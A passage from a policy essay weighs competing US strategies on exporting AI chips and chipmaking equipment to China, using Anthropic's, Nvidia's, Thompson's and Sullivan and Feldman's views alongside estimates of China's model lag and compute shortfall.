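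If this is the purpose of the controls, they would still be needed after AGI arrives. They may be needed even more, since each chip becomes more valuable when it can do the work of a skilled person. The controls would then be worth keeping until parity, or until the United States had turned its lead into an advantage that lasts without them. How long they have to last would no longer depend on when AGI arrives. An agreement between the two countries could also end them earlier.

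AGI could bring parity forward as well. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, replace some physical experiments with simulations, and get more out of the experiments that remain. Engineers would still have to test machines on real silicon, which takes time. But if China had AGI in 2030, even in small quantities, a forecast based on how long ASML's human engineers took would probably put parity too late. Early AGI would therefore leave fewer years to spare than the table shows.

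A new architecture could change the comparison without changing either date. Epoch AI points out that algorithms that depend less on fast memory would let Huawei make useful chips with the ordinary memory that China already produces in volume. Hybrid models such as Qwen's, which have fixed-size memories, are a step in that direction. Nvidia would benefit too, but its shortage of memory is less severe. If a successor to the transformer needed only a few dozen chips, the most extreme of the three possible effects on chip demand, it would not matter how long the controls lasted, because China already has that many.

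## What each view recommends, and how China's progress bears on it

People who agree about the dates can still disagree about the policy, because they may differ on how much China gains from each American chip and how quickly Chinese companies can copy an American model. There are four main recommendations. Their supporters include Mark MacCarthy, who wrote the Brookings commentary defending the sale of H200 chips, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

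| Recommendation | Supporters | Finished chips | Chipmaking equipment | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten everything | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Restrict further | Restrict further | Very powerful AI is near and takes enormous numbers of chips |
| Loosen chip controls | Mark MacCarthy, Jensen Huang | Sell more | Little discussed | China will have capable AI anyway |
| Sell chips, restrict equipment | Ben Thompson | Sell | Restrict further | China's dependence on foreign chips is worth keeping |
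| Plan for several futures | Jake Sullivan, Tal Feldman | Depends on the future | Depends on the future | Nobody knows which future is coming |

### Tightening every control

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the chip controls hadn't failed, although DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025 had convinced many people that they had. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold every year, so a Chinese model that matched American models from a year earlier should have cost about a quarter as much. DeepSeek's V3 wasn't quite that good, which he thought was worth another factor of two, so a cost of one eighth would have been normal.

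He added that companies spend such savings on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and building it would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth roughly $1 billion. Smugglers might hide a purchase of that size, but could hardly hide one of $100 billion. So even if the controls failed to stop DeepSeek, they could still determine whether China had the most powerful systems at the same time as the United States.

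The number of chips China makes now looks like a poor guide to its progress. Their combined computing power relative to Nvidia's output probably matters more. Huawei alone should make more than a million chips this year, but together they would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

In May, Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned this reasoning into policy proposals. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so Chinese models don't match them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. To bring about the first version, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end the rental of controlled chips in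 foreign data centres, and tighten controls on the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. It also wants action against companies that copy American models, and more support for American AI exports.

Like Gundlach and colleagues, Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips slows the search for better algorithms. The main weakness of its programme is that both of its scenarios for 2028 include transformative AI. Anthropic doesn't describe a 2028 in which such systems are still ten years away, although the drawbacks of strict controls would be greatest in that case.

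### Selling China more chips

Huang argued for selling chips to China in the April 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel. He divides the AI industry into five layers, from energy and chips to models and applications, and wants American companies to win in all of them. He says that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they write for Nvidia's chips, the free models they publish will run best on Nvidia's chips everywhere. If they have to write for Huawei's, countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may buy Huawei's hardware to run the models. He would still offer American companies the newest chips first.

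Patel replied that any extra compute helps a rival, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. He also doubted that sales create loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold in China for years, and strong Chinese competitors grew up anyway. American laboratories already run models on several makes of chip. Huang answered that switching away from a chip's software takes far more time and money than switching car brands. He admitted that Nvidia would be sending China compute, but questioned why that mattered.

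His plan works only if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia once they can buy its chips, and Beijing can influence that choice. According to Brookings, China approved some H200 imports, but with conditions meant to sustain its push for self-reliance. The commercial benefit is therefore uncertain, but Chinese developers could use the chips as soon as they arrived. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That is consistent with McGuire's estimate that the sales could match a year of China's own production.

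MacCarthy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which has four steps:

1. The strictest controls made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and only American chips could produce it.
2. By February 2026 progress had levelled off. More data and compute brought modest gains on selected tests, and the leading models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use.
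3. Chinese companies had built highly capable models in spite of the controls.
4. The controls therefore protect very little, while they shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

He also points out that the H200 is much less powerful than Nvidia's newer B300, and that the January rule requires sellers to vet their customers to prevent military use. These checks look weak, since the government adopted the country-wide ban in 2022 partly because resellers inside China had passed chips on.

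### Selling chips but not the machines that make them

ICLE reports that Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen the controls on the equipment China would need to make the best chips. When Trump approved the H200 sales, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he agreed with the decision and called it a return to longstanding US policy.

The two halves of Thompson's plan support each other, because selling chips to China reduces demand for Chinese ones and withholding chipmaking machines makes Chinese ones harder to produce. He thinks SMIC probably can't advance much further until a Chinese supplier develops an EUV machine. China would also keep buying chips made in Taiwan, and its dependence on them would continue to deter war. ICLE adds that once China can make comparable chips at home, the United States may be unable to restore that dependence.

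Equipment controls still have large gaps. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that without foreign tools, Chinese companies couldn't make even the small number of advanced chips and memory they make today. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply the controls to all of China instead of to named companies, and would also cover servicing machines already in the country.

Tougher rules would cost the toolmakers money. ASML made 29% of its sales in China in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that American toolmakers had some of their best years ever under the controls, because other customers made up for the lost sales. But exports of equipment to China doubled in the same period, so the toolmakers probably owed part of that success to the gaps that the bill would close.

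Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, supports the MATCH Act but would add a third element, which is to let Chinese companies keep renting American chips outside China (Schneider, Patel and Nanos, *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, podcast). He favors rentals because Washington can order the chips' owner to turn them off. He also fears retaliation, because every Nvidia server contains Chinese parts and China would have little reason to keep supplying them if it had no access to American compute. Jordan Schneider, the host, doubts that Beijing would go that far while its economy is weak. He thinks parts of the Chinese government would welcome an end to rentals, since companies would then have to buy Chinese chips.

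The off switch is of limited use because a company that has finished training a model on rented chips can copy the weights home, and turning off the chips won't get them back. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January but the Senate hasn't voted on, would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to restrict such rentals. As designed, it would cover only large clusters that a single customer could use to train a leading model, so Chinese companies could still rent chips to run the models they have.

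Thompson's plan is much better suited to AGI arriving late than early, because new equipment controls take years to affect models. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, today's chips will be obsolete and the ability to make good chips will matter much more.

### Eight possible futures

Sullivan and Feldman think the government shouldn't bet on any one date. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article that Kritik Bakis republished, they describe eight futures by combining two possible answers to each of three questions. Will AI progress reach superintelligence, or level off for a long period with uneven abilities? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to build the best models, or waiting to imitate them?

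| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main task for the United States | Role of export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Get there first and protect the lead | Tighten as far as officials can enforce |
| Yes | Hard | No | Use a unique lead responsibly | Protect chips, model weights and key staff |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defences against AI that spreads quickly | Buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
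| Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences | Not discussed |
| No | Hard | Yes | Keep innovating and get AI into wide use | Slow China without hurting sales elsewhere |
| No | Hard | No | Develop useful and safe applications | Keep critical technology at home |
| No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems before Chinese ones | Little benefit, possibly some harm |
| No | Easy | No | Make American systems the usual choice | Not discussed |

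The first answer mainly changes how much a narrow lead matters. If superintelligence is within reach, a narrow lead could be decisive, and the US government might consider a programme like the Manhattan Project. If it isn't, money is better spent on robotics, manufacturing and everyday uses of AI. The second answer determines whether there is a lasting lead to defend. The third affects urgency, and it could change suddenly, since China would probably start racing if the United States reached superintelligence.

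The table also implies, though the article doesn't say so, that the value of chip controls depends on superintelligence only when China is racing and catching up is easy. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that China is racing and a 60% chance that catching up is hard, and treats these and the chance of superintelligence as independent. There is then a 42% chance that China is racing and catching up is hard, in which case controls are valuable with or without superintelligence. There is a 28% chance that China is racing and catching up is easy. If the chance of superintelligence is 40%, that 28% splits into an 11% chance that controls buy time and a 17% chance that they do little good or some harm. If it is 80%, the figures are 22% and 6%.

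Doubts about whether a lead can last weaken the case for export controls more than doubts about superintelligence do. The two questions are related, though, because AI that improves itself might make catching up harder, and China is more likely to race if it sees rapid progress.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the future they find most likely, test each policy against the most dangerous ones, and prefer steps they can reverse. It is hard to say which chip policy is easier to reverse. Washington can refuse a sale today and permit it next year, but it can't recall a chip after delivery. Refusing a sale may also be hard to reverse, because customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei may not come back to Nvidia. Sullivan himself has criticized the H200 decision, which Brookings quotes him calling "nuts".

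The government also has limited influence over how AI develops. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion in private American AI investment in 2024. Export controls are one of the few ways Washington can affect the competition directly.

### MacCarthy's argument after the results of 2026

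The second step of MacCarthy's argument, that progress had levelled off, hasn't held up. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons both rose sharply in the months after his commentary. In May Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. AI developers also let only selected customers use their strongest models, which makes it hard to describe models as commodities.

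None of this proves that superintelligence is near. Agents still do badly at open-ended work, and MacCarthy could be right that superintelligence is a long way off even though he was wrong about a plateau. But even if progress had plateaued, his conclusion wouldn't follow. In Sullivan and Feldman's fifth future, there is no superintelligence, catching up is hard, and controls still slow a rival in fields such as hacking and weapons. MacCarthy cites their article for its first question, but he also needs to answer its second, which is whether catching up is hard.

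The third step of his argument doesn't depend on a plateau. If Chinese companies keep up despite the controls, then catching up is fairly easy, and the case for controls is weaker in every future, including those with superintelligence. This is the better part of his argument, and whether it holds depends on how far behind China is and why.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, finds a gap of four to seven months, but it compared only hacking skills. Open models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Huang says China is the largest contributor of open models, but Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best work private, and those private models might be closer to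 the American ones. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

The gap in compute is much wider, though estimates vary. In his debate with Huang, Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. Huang said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that China's is "enormous". Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China if Washington tightened the controls.

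Amodei's cost estimate allows a rough check on whether the two gaps fit together. If the compute needed for a given quality falls fourfold every year, a laboratory with k times less compute can train the same model after

ln k / ln 4 years

assuming that it uses equally good methods and that its stock of chips stays the same. A tenfold shortage then means a delay of 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The table works backwards from each lag to the shortage that would explain it.

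| Comparison | Lag | Shortage of compute that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and American models (Amodei, January 2025) | 7 to 10 months | 2.2 to 3.2 times |
| Best open models (Epoch AI) | About 4 months | 1.6 times |
| Hacking skills (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Anthropic's aim for 2028 | 12 to 24 months | 4 to 16 times |

The first row fits well, and Amodei separately guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the big American laboratories. The last row also fits, since an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of about 21 months. The middle two rows don't fit, because a tenfold national shortage should have left Chinese models much further behind.

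Some of the difference may have ordinary causes. American compute is divided among several competing companies, and much of it serves customers, so the largest American training run may not be ten times larger than the largest Chinese one. If methods improve faster than fourfold a year, every lag becomes shorter. Chinese engineers are also very good. ICLE describes how DeepSeek, limited to chips with slow connections, reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips. But the workaround took up scarce engineers' time and left less of each chip for computation.

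A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as press reports in November suggested, a model four months behind the leader handles tasks about half as long. A model seven months behind handles tasks just over a quarter as long, and one 12 months behind, a tenth as long. So a constant lag in months doesn't show that China has stopped improving or that the American lead is unimportant.

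### Copying, smuggling and rented chips

MacCarthy treats the short lag as evidence that the controls don't work, while Anthropic treats it as evidence that Chinese companies have found ways around them.

One way is distillation, which means training a model to imitate another. A company opens thousands of accounts under false pretences, sends an American model a huge number of questions, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This gives the company much of the benefit of experiments it never had to run. Anthropic says distillation still takes a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls can hinder it, but the more direct remedy is to find and block the accounts.

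Smuggling brings in chips that China can't legally buy. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found plans and sites worth over $3 billion that rely on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (in Ukrainian). That sum includes buildings and power. Both amounts are larger than the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide, but smaller than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to conceal.

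Chinese companies can legally rent restricted chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres.

These routes support Anthropic's claim that chips still matter, because companies wouldn't go to such trouble for chips they didn't need. Several companies have also said that chips matter. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told an interviewer that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". People who want to buy chips have a reason to complain, but such remarks also embarrass a government that wants self-reliance.

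MacCarthy's best counterexample is GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. He says it rivals American models at coding, costs much less to use, and relies entirely on Chinese chips. If so, a Chinese company can build a strong model without American hardware. But GLM-5 could still have learned from American models' answers, and one success doesn't show that China has enough chips to meet demand for such models. Anthropic, citing the US government and press reports, says that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, even though it has every reason to please Beijing.

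If copying explains most of China's short lag, Chinese models should do worst on new kinds of tasks, where there are few answers from American models to learn from, and the lag should grow once American companies block the accounts used for copying. If Chinese skill explains it, blocking those accounts should change little. Nobody has yet tested this on a large scale.

Export controls that would work without smuggling or foreign rentals aren't worth much if the government can't stop either. Washington could end most large rentals with one law, because the owners are companies it can regulate. Smuggling is harder to stop, and copying is hardest, because a company that sells a model's answers to the public can't easily tell a customer from a competitor. Tighter controls would probably lengthen China's lag, but Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months depends on more success against all three than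 the record so far supports.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

Anthropic and Nvidia would both profit from the policies they recommend. The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* explains how each type of control divides the American industry. Limits on equipment hurt toolmakers but help chip producers by slowing their Chinese competitors. Chip designers lose from limits on chips, while American cloud companies gain because Chinese data centres have less to offer.

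Anthropic sells access to models, so it gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips and can't copy its work. It also competes with other buyers for scarce hardware. Huang complained to Patel that the United States was giving up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company".

In October 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Yet customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Both figures could be accurate, since a company based in Beijing can use its chips in Malaysia. At that rate Chinese customers bring Nvidia roughly $32 billion a year, and some of that business may depend on the foreign data centres that Anthropic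 wants to put off limits. Nvidia also gains when equipment controls hold back Huawei, so Thompson's combination would probably suit it better than the others.

Huang resigned on 12 November while Nvidia's board was investigating reports that foreign intelligence services had targeted him. NPR had not confirmed the reports of spying when it published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026), and China's foreign ministry calls them baseless. His departure doesn't affect whether his argument is right, but it leaves chip sales without their most influential supporter while Congress considers new limits.

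### First arrival and wide use

Much of the case for strict controls assumes that it matters greatly who builds the most powerful AI first. But Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses them most at home, whose systems the rest of the world adopts, and which societies stay stable. It considers model quality most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. Huang says applications matter most.

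Wide use of AI could outweigh having a better model. Suppose American models can do 60% of office tasks and Chinese models 45%, but a fifth of American offices use them fully, compared with two fifths of Chinese offices. AI would then do 12% of the office work in the United States and 18% in China. AGI would raise the share of tasks that models can do, but not necessarily the share of offices that use them fully, because organisations take time to change how they work.

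The exception is an AI that quickly improves itself. In Sullivan and Feldman's most extreme case, whoever has it first pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up, so a lead of a few months could matter more than years of wide use. Otherwise, wide use becomes more important as copying gets easier.

Supporters of wide use disagree about chip sales. Huang expects sales to spread American technology along with the Chinese models that run on it. Anthropic expects the opposite, because China could use American chips at home and export its own. Amodei's essay contains some support for this. He and a co-author noted in January 2025 that there were no significant clusters of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which they took as a sign that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home. American chips would ease that shortage and leave more of Huawei's chips for foreign customers.

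Thompson suggests a way to compete for foreign users without selling chips to China. He argues in Stratechery that the leading American laboratories will be fine despite Chinese models, but that the United States needs open models of its own. The United States is currently behind in open models, and Schneider and colleagues discuss why no American laboratory has built a better one than DeepSeek or its Chinese rival Kimi. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that wants a free model to run on its own machines will probably choose a Chinese one, even if the best American model, available only as a paid service, is a year ahead.
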